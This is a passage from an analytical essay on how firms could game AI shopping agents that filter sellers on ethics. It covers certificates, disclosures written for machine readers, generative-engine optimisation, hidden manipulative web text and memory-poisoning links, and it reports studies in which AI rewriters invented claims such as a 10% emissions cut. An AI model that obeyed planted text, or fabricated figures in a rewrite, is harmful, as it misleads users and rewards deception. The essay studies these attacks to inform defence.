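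Nestlé rejects the criticism. In the Los Angeles Times' *B Corp certification process questioned from inside its ranks* (2023), its head of public affairs, Rob Cameron, pointed to Nespresso's work on regenerative agriculture and recycling, and argued that B Lab holds all certified companies to the same clear standards. B Lab told the BBC that bigger businesses can have a bigger impact and need more rigorous checks. In a statement to Progressive Grocer for *Dr. Bronner's Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification*, it described better business as a journey and promised new standards shaped by feedback from its community.

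Dr. Bronner's considers the new version a definite improvement, but objects that B Lab still doesn't require large multinationals to get outside certification for their agricultural supply chains. The British pet food company Scrumbles also left in 2025, complaining that B Lab cared more about adding members than about making progress.

The disagreement is partly about what a certificate is for. If a multinational has to improve its conduct to qualify, admitting it could do more good than admitting a hundred small firms that already behaved well, but if it can qualify with little change, it gets the reputation that those small firms earned. The answer depends on how much large companies change to qualify, which the certificate doesn't show.

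An agent that accepts only B Corps would now exclude Dr. Bronner's, although leaving the scheme did not make the company's conduct worse. This would be a false rejection for a user who cares about conduct. The agent might also get conflicting signals while a company is leaving. Dr. Bronner's had paid its certification fee through September 2025 but began taking the logo off its packaging in February.

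### What an agent sees of a certificate

Most shoppers know what only a handful of certification marks stand for. An agent can recognize hundreds and could look up the rules behind each, which ought to make weak marks less useful to firms. But the agent may save time by checking only whether a product has a certificate, which is often the easiest thing to check in the product data that sellers supply.

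Google's *Certification*, a help page for merchants, sets out one such format. The seller enters the names of the authority and the certificate, and in some cases a code and a value, such as an energy class. The format has no field for the certificate's date or for what it covers. This suits its main purpose of displaying legally required labels, such as the European Union's energy label. But an agent that judged growers' pay from a record like this would lack most of the information it needed.

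GS1, the organization behind product barcodes, offers a better format called *Certification*, which has fields for the audit date, end date, scope and current status, and a link to the issuer's own record. It can also limit a certificate to a given combination of company, product and location, such as shirts that one supplier sews at one of its two factories.

Schema.org has adopted many of these fields, but few websites appear to use them. According to Google's counts for 2026, Schema.org's general property for certificates, *hasCertification*, is on between 10,000 and 100,000 web domains, while *certificationStatus*, which shows whether a certificate is still active, is on fewer than 1,000. Some sites may give an expiry date instead, but a firm that leaves a lapsed certificate on its product page will often look the same as one that has renewed. Nothing in these formats stops a firm from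 copying another company's certificate number either, so an agent would have to check with the issuer to catch a forgery.

A firm may not need to forge anything. Suppose the roaster from the earlier example buys 6% of its beans from a Colombian cooperative with a fair-pay certificate, and the rest as cheaply as it can. The table shows two ways of recording the certificate on the page for its breakfast blend. The scheme and details are invented.

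| Field | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Fair Harvest Council | Fair Harvest Council |
| Certificate | Fair Grower Standard | Fair Grower Standard |
| Code | FH-20418 | FH-20418 |
| Subject | | A cooperative in Huila, Colombia |
| Scope | | Green coffee grown by its members |
| Audit date | | March 14, 2024 |
| End date | | March 13, 2027 |

A filter that excludes coffee without a fair-pay certificate would accept the blend based on the short record. An agent could work out from the full record that the certificate belongs to a cooperative and doesn't cover the blend. But neither record includes how much of the cooperative's coffee is in the bag.

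At the costs in the earlier example, paying fairly for 6% of the beans takes $3,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for all of them. If the roaster also spends $15,000 on text for agents and $5,000 on fees to the scheme, it keeps $57,000 of the $80,000 that passing the filter is worth. Lying would leave it $65,000 but risk a $200,000 loss, so the narrow certificate is more profitable on average if the yearly chance of being caught lying exceeds 4%. This assumes that the certificate itself causes no scandal, which it probably won't, since everything in the record is true. A competitor that paid all its growers fairly but had no certificate would fail the same filter.

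## How can a firm write its disclosures for an automated reader?

A firm without a certificate can still describe itself. Large companies do this in annual reports, sustainability reports and questionnaire answers, and they can usually choose much of what to include.

Investors have used software to read company filings for two decades, and there is good evidence that companies adapted to it. No study appears to have examined whether companies also rewrite their reports to suit shopping agents.

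### How companies adapted to investors' software

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied 324,607 annual and quarterly reports that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly before 2017. The SEC's website logs every download. The researchers counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day or if the log identified it as a web crawler. Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. Five of the ten heaviest machine users were hedge funds known for algorithmic trading.

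A company can expect its next report to have roughly the same readers as its last, so the researchers measured expected machine readership by the machine downloads of a company's reports over the previous year. Companies with more machine readers wrote reports that software could process more easily, for example with clearly marked tables. An increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with a rise of up to 0.24 standard deviations in this kind of readability. Other downloads showed no such relationship.

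It is harder to show that companies also changed their tone for machines, because companies with many machine readers may differ from others in other ways. The researchers used an event that affected machines more than people. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial reports, and it became a leading tool for software that rates tone. Until then, analysts had mostly used a general list from Harvard, but almost three quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have begun avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

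The data fit this prediction. Companies with many machine readers and those with few followed similar trends until 2011, then diverged. After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with 9 to 11 fewer negative words from the new list per 10,000 words of text, compared with an average of 163. Words from the Harvard list showed no such decline. Across all reports, "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged" were among the words whose use fell most. According to Cao's summary, the published version adds the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, as a second event, and finds a stronger effect among companies that need outside finance or have less to fear from lawsuits.

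The change in wording was small, and it doesn't prove that companies misled anyone. A company that writes "sales were lower" instead of "sales declined" gives the same information. But the results suggest that companies respond to a machine's criteria once they can learn them, even if nobody tells them to.

A language model treats "were lower" and "declined" as equivalent, so a company has to influence it in other ways. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago says that some ways of writing a disclosure get favourable responses from language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*. A company can find them with little expertise by asking a model to rate a draft, revising it and asking again. The D&O Diary (2025) describes a study by Professor Bar-Hava, who thinks the most innovative companies already write with machine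 scoring in mind, though she examined only 27 firms.

### Rewriting climate reports for an AI judge

In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a company could gain from such rewriting. They used 1,416 European companies' 2022 answers to two questions about their emissions targets and their progress toward them. The questions came from a yearly climate questionnaire sent to companies by CDP, an organization that names the best performers in an "A List". The list included 147 of the companies studied.

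An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares texts, assessed the answers in two ways. First, it rated each answer from 1 to 5, with a sample answer worth 5 as a guide. Second, it compared each answer with 24 others, and the score was the percentage of these comparisons the answer would be expected to win. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, prompted to consider accuracy, specificity, completeness and clarity, and to ignore length. With both methods, companies on the A List generally scored higher than the rest.

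The researchers then picked 100 companies that weren't on the A List and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite their answers. They told the model that the company wanted to be on the list, and asked for tangible actions, measurable progress and terms that would make the company seem "more environmentally driven". The model wrote one version without any limits. For a second, they told it not to present plans as completed actions or targets as results. For a third, it also had to keep the original word count.

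One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigeration gas. With both limits in place, the model mainly corrected the English. When it could write more, it added that the company was introducing advanced energy-efficient technologies. Without any limits, the model also made up a claim that the company had already cut its gas use by 10%.

The table shows the average scores before and after rewriting. The gap is how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match those of the A List, as a share of the whole scale.

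| | Original | Facts and length fixed | Facts fixed | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| Average share of comparisons won (%) | 48.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| Gap to the A List, ratings | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gap to the A List, comparisons | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Rewriting raised scores by 0.63 points out of 5, which almost closed the gap to the top companies. The judge gave most answers a 3 or a 4, so strong and weak answers started close together, and a small gain was enough to mix them. Comparisons spread the answers over the whole scale, so the gap was larger at the start. Rewriting narrowed it by about the same amount, but a third of it remained.

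So comparisons held up better but weren't much harder to influence. They also need 24 queries per answer instead of one. Because they measure a company only against others, the average score would stay at 50% even if every company rewrote its answers. An honest company that left its text alone would score lower if the others rewrote theirs.

Weak answers gained the most. Some first rated between 1 and 2 rose by about two points, but few answers ended up above 4, and none went from 1 to 4. If an agent required a minimum rating of this kind, rewriting would help a poor performer pass a lenient filter more easily than a strict one.

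It is less clear how much of the gain came from wording alone. Several of the rewrites that were supposed to keep the facts fixed contained invented actions or percentages, which is unsurprising because their prompt also required measurable progress and prohibited only presenting plans as achievements. Chuang and colleagues consider the version with fixed facts and length the best approximation of a purely cosmetic change, so the gain from wording may be closer to 0.24 points than to 0.56. Some rewrites in that version replaced useful information with platitudes.

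Longer rewrites tended to raise scores more. To check whether length alone caused this, the researchers duplicated the text of each original answer, and most scores fell slightly. They conclude that the added content caused the gains. But repeated text is easy to detect, so the test doesn't rule out that new sentences with no substance could also raise scores.

The study provides little evidence about whether the judge can recognise good conduct. CDP chooses its A List by scoring companies' questionnaire answers, so the experiment compares one reader of company reports with another. It also covers only one year and one region, and because the same model did the rewriting and the judging, it may have favoured its own style. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a replication with a newer one. Newer models should be better at judging but also better at writing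 for judges, so it is unclear how the results would change.

Companies already use AI to help write their reports. In late 2025, Kovarova-Simecek, Koller and colleagues surveyed 85 listed companies, nearly all in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, for *Gen-AI in IR 2.0*. They found that 60% used AI in investor relations, up from 19% in a 2023 survey, and 50 of the 75 that answered a further question used it to create content for reports. A master's thesis at Aalto University, *The impact of generative AI on investment relations quality*, used an AI tool to score 1,979 letters from the chief executives of Nordic companies. By the tool's standards, small companies' letters became more readable and credible after ChatGPT's launch, but this before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the improvement.

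Writing disclosures with AI may make them less informative, even when the firm isn't trying to deceive anyone. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls, finds that AI-generated language is more positive but doesn't seem to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead tended to use less of it. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports that AI-generated sentences in US companies' risk disclosures rose by 38% after ChatGPT's launch, and that investors seemed to learn less from disclosures that relied more on AI.

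### Web pages instead of PDFs

A company can also make its report easier for an AI system to find and read. *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting* describes a project by USTP, an Austrian university of applied sciences, with the HHL Leipzig Graduate School of Management and nexxar, a Vienna agency. Between September and November 2025, the team asked ChatGPT more than 2,500 questions about 20 listed European companies and sorted the sources it cited. The companies' own material accounted for 85% of citations, and media reports for 3%.

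ChatGPT cited companies with reports in HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, about three times as often as those with PDFs (10,855 versus 3,557 times), according to the slides for *KI als neuer Stakeholder* (2026), a webinar by the consulting firm Forvis Mazars and nexxar. In a separate check of about 200 answers, 71% were correct for companies with HTML reports, compared with 54% for those with PDFs.

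Nexxar has an interest in this result because it sells online reports. Its chief executive, Eloy Barrantes, presents the findings as advice to companies in IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?*. The finding is plausible, since software often has to reconstruct the tables in a PDF, but the factor of three may overstate the advantage. Companies that pay for an online report may also have better websites in general. An online report has many pages that ChatGPT can cite separately. Many of the questions also mentioned the annual report by name, so it is unsurprising that ChatGPT cited it so often.

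For an ethical filter, the more important difference is how often ChatGPT cited sources outside the company. On sustainability questions, these made up 6.6% of citations for companies with online reports and 15.9% for those with PDFs. Barrantes sees outside sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia mainly as a cause of errors, which is reasonable for questions about a company's debt. But a newspaper or a union may have information about how the company treats its workers that the company would never publish. The Forvis Mazars slides list control over the narrative among the reasons to write clearly for AI.

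Yet much of the advice in the slides would make reports more honest. They recommend giving each figure with its unit and year, and avoiding vague claims, such as saying that emissions fell "significantly". In one of their model sentences, a company admits that it had no internal carbon price in 2024.

### Format, emphasis, omission and falsehood

A firm can change a report's format, shift its emphasis, leave facts out or state falsehoods, and an agent needs different defences against each. Suppose the roaster from the earlier examples pays growers $3.40 a pound for 6% of its beans and $2.00 for the rest, or about $2.08 on average, and publishes all these figures in a PDF.

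If the roaster moves all the figures to a clearly labelled table on a web page, it changes only their format. This is not gaming, because an agent can then see more easily how little the roaster pays for most of its beans. The roaster would be gaming the agent if it put only the $3.40 on the web page and left the other figures in a PDF that agents rarely open.

The roaster could also keep every figure on the page but open with ten paragraphs about the growers who earn $3.40 and leave the average to the end. A careful reader would still find the average, but *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a language model would take it into account.

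The researchers wrote a paragraph for each of 12 US companies disclosing a specific risk, such as a settlement payment. They inserted it into text from a company filing and asked a model for an investment judgement. In a text of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, the paragraph raised the probability that the model would advise selling by 3.2 percentage points. As the researchers added unrelated text, the paragraph's effect became indistinguishable from that of a neutral one somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. But even at 128,000 tokens, the model correctly reported the risk for all 12 companies when asked about it directly.

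The same happened in 20 real annual reports, where removing a risk disclosure made almost no difference to the model's judgement. More capable models did better, and the largest openly available one's judgement still shifted by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. But when a model worked from summaries of the text, the paragraph had no effect at any length, because the summaries left it out. An agent that compares dozens of firms may well use summaries to save time.

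Liu and Liu call their draft very preliminary. Their questions were about investments, and they didn't test whether a company could hide bad news by making a disclosure longer. If the result carries over to ethical filters, an agent would answer correctly when asked whether a firm has paid a settlement to its workers, but might still recommend that firm to a user who asks to buy from a fair employer.

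Omission is harder to notice. If the roaster deletes the $2.00 and the $2.08, everything left on the page is true, and an agent will notice that the figures are missing only if it knows that a complete account would include them. It can't treat vagueness as a sign that a firm is hiding something, because vague reports are so common. *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* describes how Kim and her colleagues used language models to analyse more than 15,000 documents that over 2,100 US companies published between 1998 and 2023. As sustainability reporting spread, the average report became less specific, contained relatively fewer figures in its text and used more promotional language. Thin reports from newcomers explain part of this, but specificity and the use of figures also declined among companies that had reported for years.

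Almost all of these reports predate the use of chatbots for shopping, so companies didn't make them vague to please agents. Kim thinks outside pressure worked best where compliance was easy to see. Companies quickly began publishing reports and adopting frameworks, which are sets of rules about what to disclose. In 2022, more than 80% of the reports that followed one major framework, GRI, also followed another, SASB. But the researchers found no consistent evidence that adopting a framework improved a report's content. An agent that checks only for a report and a well-known framework would get little information about what the company discloses, let alone what it does.

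An agent that rewarded the amount a company discloses, as critics accuse some ESG ratings of doing, could end up favouring heavy polluters. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, used language models to analyse the climate disclosures of 828 US-listed companies. Larger companies and those with higher emissions disclosed more commitments and actions, but these didn't consistently come with numerical targets. Greenwashing detection software is not yet a dependable remedy, because existing tools typically rely on surface patterns that don't carry over well to new cases, according to *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (Braun, Ong and colleagues, 2026).

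Finally, the roaster could falsely claim that it pays $3.40 for all its beans. An agent that reads only the roaster's page can't detect this, just as the judge in the climate experiment couldn't know that a 10% cut was invented. But anyone with the invoices could prove the claim false. Chuang and colleagues point out that company officers have to sign off on their climate disclosures, which should discourage outright invention.

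A firm may also have little to gain from lying. In the climate experiment, removing the ban on presenting plans as achievements raised the average rating by only 0.07 points, from 3.52 to 3.59. The true difference between lying and not lying may be larger, because some rewrites under the ban also contained invented facts. But vague plans, stronger verbs and phrases about a greener future seem to account for a good part of the improvement, and these would be hard to prove false.

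## How can a firm change what an agent finds about it on the web?

A careful agent will look for what newspapers, unions, courts and former employees have written about a firm, as well as what the firm publishes about itself. Suppose the roaster from the earlier examples promises fair pay on its website, but a newspaper has reported that it pays some growers late, a union has published a similar complaint, and a group of growers has sued. The roaster can't delete these documents, but it can influence whether the agent's search returns them.

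### From search to answer

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies of GEO and related topics. The survey breaks down the chance that an AI answer cites a given source into three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(system searches the web) × P(search finds the source) × P(system cites the source once found)

In one study of Swiss queries, ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of runs and searched in the other 42% or so. Suppose its search finds the newspaper story half the time, and it cites the story in 60% of those cases. It would then cite the story in about 13% of answers. An agent told to always search would cite it in 30%. If the roaster halves the chance that a search finds the story, without changing the story itself, that 30% falls to 15%.

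A firm may find it easier to influence a check on its record than to get onto a shortlist. Martinez cites a test of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in 3.3% of answers to general requests. An agent that checks a firm's record already has the firm's name, and the firm's own pages will usually match a search for that name.

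### Rewriting pages for AI search

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *GEO*. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and asked it to write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and measured how much of the answer drew on that page, giving more weight to earlier sentences.

Adding quotations raised the page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. This result is the main source of the popular claim that GEO raises visibility by up to 40%. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, while stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The shares add up to 100%, so other pages lost what the rewritten page gained. A roaster could use these methods to make its blog post take up more of an answer, leaving less room for the newspaper story.

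As Martinez points out, the rewritten page was always among the five that the model read, so the experiment couldn't show whether a search would have found it. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) added the search step, using a system with 171,003 documents. When the researchers rewrote only the main text of pages, the pages appeared in the top 20 results about 9% less often, and answers cited them about 6% less often. In C-SEO Bench, another test that Martinez reviews, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same method.

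In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published their rewritten pages online and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank them. They invented 80 brands and gave each six versions of one product, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One version had the original text, and the other five were each rewritten with a different GEO method. CORE, which revises text repeatedly based on how AI models rank it, produced the top-ranked version for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with 17% expected by chance.

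These figures probably overstate what a real firm could achieve. The researchers gave the AI systems the pages' addresses, so the systems didn't have to find them, and had tuned some of CORE's text using ChatGPT's own rankings. The methods also rewrote customer reviews, which an honest shop wouldn't do. Results also varied with the model and page order. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked CORE's version last on average. With equal prices, CORE won for 82.5% of brands on Gemini when the page order was random, but for less than 30% under two fixed orders.

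The method that adds statistics can easily make a description false. Its prompt allowed hypothetical data, and a checking program flagged all 80 of its descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support. A roaster that used a similar prompt to describe its growers' pay could publish invented wages without intending to lie.

### Burying a bad record

A firm can also publish so much favourable material that critical documents make up a small part of what an agent reads. Semafor's *AI is the latest gatekeeper between brands and buyers* (2026) reports that some companies have begun generating large amounts of positive content to rank better in AI results. The Business Times reports that experts in AI marketing often recommend publishing more, and the head of the cabinet seller RTA Store imagines spending up to $12,000 a month to attract agents. Neither article mentions content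 about ethics.

Publishing more favourable pages could make an agent less likely to find critical ones. Suppose there are 12 relevant pages about the roaster, three of them critical, and an agent reads five at random. It misses all three critical pages 16% of the time. If the roaster adds 30 favourable pages and the agent still reads five, it misses them 68% of the time.

A search engine may rank a major newspaper far above a company blog, but models don't always give credible sources priority. Martinez cites experiments in which models given conflicting sources preferred text that closely matched the question, often over text with signs of credibility such as scientific references. A page that directly answers whether the roaster pays its growers fairly might therefore influence an agent more than a long investigation that mentions the roaster halfway through.

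Companies have long sold ways to bury unwelcome news. In a report on a scheme that used fake lawsuits, Fortune (2016) described a reputation firm that promised to control the search results for clients' names. The article also noted that exposing such a scheme could draw new attention to the stories clients wanted to bury.

Pushing a story off the first page of results may work less well on agents than on people. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) found that in half of the searches examined, Microsoft's Bing Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth place. An agent can also search for the roaster's name together with "lawsuit" or "unpaid growers", and few of the favourable pages would match those searches. This tactic should therefore work best against an agent that makes one general search and reads only a few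 results.

In the closest real case to an ethical filter, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports in *GEO Experiment* that AI answers associated it with high staff turnover. The agency had many good stories it had never made public, such as former employees hiring it at their new companies. It then published a piece about its turnover. The agency says that Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited the piece the same day, and that language models stopped mentioning high turnover after two citations.

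This case concerns how a firm treats its workers, or at least whether they want to stay. It suggests that a single page can sometimes be enough to change what an agent finds, especially when little else has been written on the subject. But the agency sells marketing services and reported the result itself. Publishing the new piece would be gaming only if it made the agency look like a better employer than it is.

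### Using other people's websites

Claims on other sites may help a firm more than claims on its own site. Google vice-president Robby Stein has said that AI search finds business recommendations by checking what is written on other sites, according to Search Engine Journal. Martinez also cites a study in which AI search engines relied heavily on outside coverage. But that study had industry support, and it doesn't show that getting such coverage would lead to more recommendations for a firm.

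Reputation firms already work on changing what AI systems find about companies. Anthony Will, who runs Reputation Resolutions, advises companies to earn credible mentions on other sites, reinforce positive reviews, and keep their entries in Wikipedia and its database Wikidata accurate. In Fortune (2026), Matt Blumberg of Markup AI, which sells software for reviewing marketing content, recommends responding to nearly every negative review because AI systems increasingly pick them up.

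All of these methods can be used honestly, and sometimes a firm badly needs them. An AI system generated a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company Wolf River Electric over deceptive sales practices. The company sued in March 2025, saying that customers had ended their contracts after seeing the claim, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. An ethical filter that relied on the claim would have rejected the firm over a nonexistent lawsuit. Spin Sucks, a public relations site, recommends correcting such errors with new articles on the firm's own site and genuine coverage elsewhere. The agency Bospar (2026) says it ran such a campaign for RealSense after several AI systems generated claims that the company was out of business.

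A dishonest firm could use the same channels. The roaster might pay for articles that look independent, post reviews while posing as former workers, or remove the lawsuit from an encyclopedia entry. Fake reviews and paid articles are familiar problems, but there seems to be no documented case of a firm using them to mislead AI systems about its ethics.

### Text aimed at the AI

Some web text is written to steer an AI system rather than inform a reader. Nestaas and colleagues call this a preference manipulation attack. The text might be an instruction hidden from human visitors or a wildly exaggerated claim. The researchers tested both on AI products available in early 2024, mostly using web pages for fictional products.

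In one test, researchers asked Bing Copilot to choose among cameras from established brands and cameras the researchers had made up. Copilot recommended the fake cameras 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% with it, slightly more often than the real ones (57.9%). The search request pointed Copilot to the researchers' site, so the fake cameras didn't have to rank in the search results on their own. The manipulation also worked in a separate test that used information about the researchers' own lab and didn't name a site in the request.

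The text can be on a different page from that of the product or firm that benefits. Nestaas and colleagues placed some on a separate page to promote one invented newspaper and suppress its competitors. This succeeded at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with at least 95% for text on a product's own page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that had influenced it. A firm could therefore use a page with no visible connection to itself and deny involvement.

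Attacks on rivals' records are especially relevant to ethical filters. In tests of plugins, which are outside tools that a language model can choose to use, some plugin descriptions made baseless accusations that competing providers were unethical. Ordinary praise gave a plugin little advantage, but extreme claims about it or its rivals helped it more. The accusations were combined with other attempts to influence the model's choice, so the tests don't show their separate effect. If such accusations worked on a shopping agent, a coffee roaster with poor conduct could get a fair-paying rival excluded by inventing a scandal. Such attacks are publicly known only from experiments.

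When several sellers manipulate the same AI, they can all end up worse off. Nestaas and colleagues had AI search engines choose among four products and varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. A seller gained by adding such text no matter how many competitors already had, but each product did worse when all four pages contained it than when none did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend any product when it encountered several manipulation attempts.

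This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did. The table shows an invented example with two roasters. The first number in each cell is how many times out of 100 requests an agent recommends the first roaster, and the second number is how many times it recommends the second. The agent may recommend both or neither.

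| | Second roaster doesn't manipulate | Second roaster manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| First roaster doesn't manipulate | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| First roaster manipulates | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

A roaster gains 20 recommendations by manipulating, whatever its rival does. If both manipulate, each gets 40 instead of the 60 it would get if neither did. Paying growers fairly doesn't remove this pressure, because a roaster that does so but refuses to manipulate may drop to 20.

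The roasters might both refrain from manipulating if they compete in the same market every month. Suppose each would respond to the other's manipulation by manipulating every month from then on, and next month's recommendations are worth a fraction *d* of this month's. A roaster then does at least as well by refraining if 60/(1 − *d*) is at least 80 + 40*d*/(1 − *d*), which is true when *d* is at least one half. But this requires each roaster to notice the other's manipulation, and hidden text is hard to notice.

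*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses such repeated games and concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack. The example suggests how this can happen. If a defence halves the effect of every manipulation, the four payoffs become 70, 60, 50 and 40. Firms gain less from manipulating but also lose less from retaliation, so *d* must still be at least one half.

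### Planting a recommendation in the agent's memory

Real companies have tried to influence AI assistants in a more lasting way, by planting favourable statements about themselves in the memory that many assistants can keep between conversations. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in emails over 60 days and found 50 such attempts by 31 companies. The links typically appeared to offer an AI summary of a page. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and food, and ready-made tools had made the technique easy to use.

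Microsoft gives no overall success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Most of the published examples try to make the assistant treat a company as a trusted source, and one inserts a whole advertisement. None makes a claim about workers, animals or the environment.

Even so, a general statement of trust could affect an ethical filter. An assistant that remembered the roaster as an authority on coffee farming might rely on the roaster's account of growers' pay over the newspaper's. Microsoft also warns that an assistant treats planted instructions as the user's own preferences. A firm could therefore change the preferences the agent attributes to the user, and might not need to change the evidence about its conduct.

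## Does ethical screening reward signals rather than conduct?

An agent can reward only what it can detect, so every ethical filter rewards firms for their signals. It also rewards good conduct if that is the cheapest way to produce those signals. Economists have studied this problem in hiring and teaching since the 1970s, and computer scientists later studied it in automated decisions. Most of their results apply to a coffee roaster that wants to appear to pay fairly.

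### When a signal separates good firms from bad ones

Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a diploma. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argues that the diploma can be informative even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as getting an education takes less money, time or effort for productive people. If it takes the same for everyone, everyone gets the same amount of education, and employers can't use it to tell applicants apart.

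His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y*\* raises a worker's pay by 1. That is worthwhile for the first group only if *y*\* is below 1, and for the second only if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. If education cost both groups *y*, no one would meet a requirement above 1 and everyone would meet one below 1.

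A certificate might meet Spence's condition, because it is easier to get for a roaster that already pays its growers well. That roaster just has to show an auditor its invoices, while a low-paying one must raise its pay, forge invoices or find a lenient auditor. A paragraph about caring for growers doesn't meet the condition, because both roasters can write one equally easily. Spence adds that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a certificate that requires a lot of paperwork may be easiest to get for firms with large compliance departments, in which case it is better evidence of a firm's size than of its growers' pay.

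A signal must also cost bad firms more than they would gain from it, which is why *y*\* has to be above 1. If a certificate costs an honest roaster $5,000 and a dishonest one $20,000, but passing the filter brings in $80,000, both will get it.

Signals work better in the job market than in ethical shopping for two reasons. First, employers eventually find out how productive their workers are, and in Spence's model they adjust their pay offers until their beliefs match what they see. Coffee drinkers get no such feedback, so an agent could go on trusting a signal long after it had stopped separating good firms from bad ones. Second, employers also have some direct but imperfect information about applicants, and *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) studies a version of the model that includes it. An agent that reads news stories as well as labels has similar information, but only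 if someone has investigated the firm.

Accurate sorting can also be wasteful. Suppose Spence's two groups of workers are equal in size. Without education as a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the first group gets 1 and the second gets 2 minus an education cost of more than 0.5, so both groups are worse off and neither is more productive. Similarly, an ethical filter could identify the fairest roasters without leading any roaster to pay growers more. It would still help some growers by shifting sales to roasters that already paid well.

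### What a firm does when it falls short

Whether a filter changes conduct depends on what a firm does when it doesn't yet pass. Suppose passing is worth $100,000 to a firm whose score is 4 points too low. The firm can gain each point by improving its conduct, which costs $20,000, or by improving only its signals, which costs $5,000. It would come out $20,000 ahead if it spent $80,000 on better conduct, but $80,000 ahead if it spent $20,000 on gaming the filter.

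The table shows what happens at other costs.

| Cost per point through conduct | Cost per point through signals | Left after improving | Left after gaming | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 80 | Game |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 40 | Game |
| 20 | 22 | 20 | 12 | Improve |
| 30 | 5 | −20 | 80 | Game |
| 30 | 28 | −20 | −12 | Neither |
| 4 | 5 | 84 | 80 | Improve |

The firm improves its conduct only if a point costs less that way than through signals, and less than 25, since four points must cost less than 100. Making gaming more expensive therefore doesn't always lead to better conduct. In the fifth row, it makes the firm give up. In the last row, conduct is cheap, perhaps because the firm recovers most of what it spends. For example, if better-paid growers delivered better beans, the roaster might recover 16 of the 20 it spends on each point.

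If passing the filter became more valuable, gaming would still be the better choice, and more firms would find it worthwhile. If passing were worth 200, improving would leave the firm with 120 and gaming with 180, still a difference of 60. When passing is worth 100, gaming is profitable for any firm less than 20 points short, but improving is profitable only for those less than 5 points short. A firm 10 points short, which may treat its growers much worse, can pass at a profit only by gaming. At a value of 200, the limits rise to 40 and 10 points. As agents handle more sales, then, firms with worse and worse conduct could start gaming the filters.

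Many firms would probably improve both their signals and their conduct. The easy tricks may run out, so that the first point gained through signals costs 5, the second 15, the third 25 and the fourth 35. A firm that wanted four points would then fake the first two for 20 and earn the other two through conduct for 40. The filter would have caused a real improvement, but only half as large as the score suggests.

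These calculations leave out the chance of getting caught, which *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies as missing from models of this kind. They also assume that firms decide by rational calculation, and the history of earlier labels and ratings is a better guide to what firms do.

### Raising the bar

If the agent provider can predict how much firms will game, it can set a stricter standard to compensate. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting contestants. The Contestant reads the rule and can change its features, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant that would otherwise be rejected changes its features only if doing so gets it accepted and costs less than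 2. The Jury wants its decision to match what the Contestant was like before the change.

Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school might consider the number of books in applicants' homes when deciding whom to admit. Parents who knew this could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

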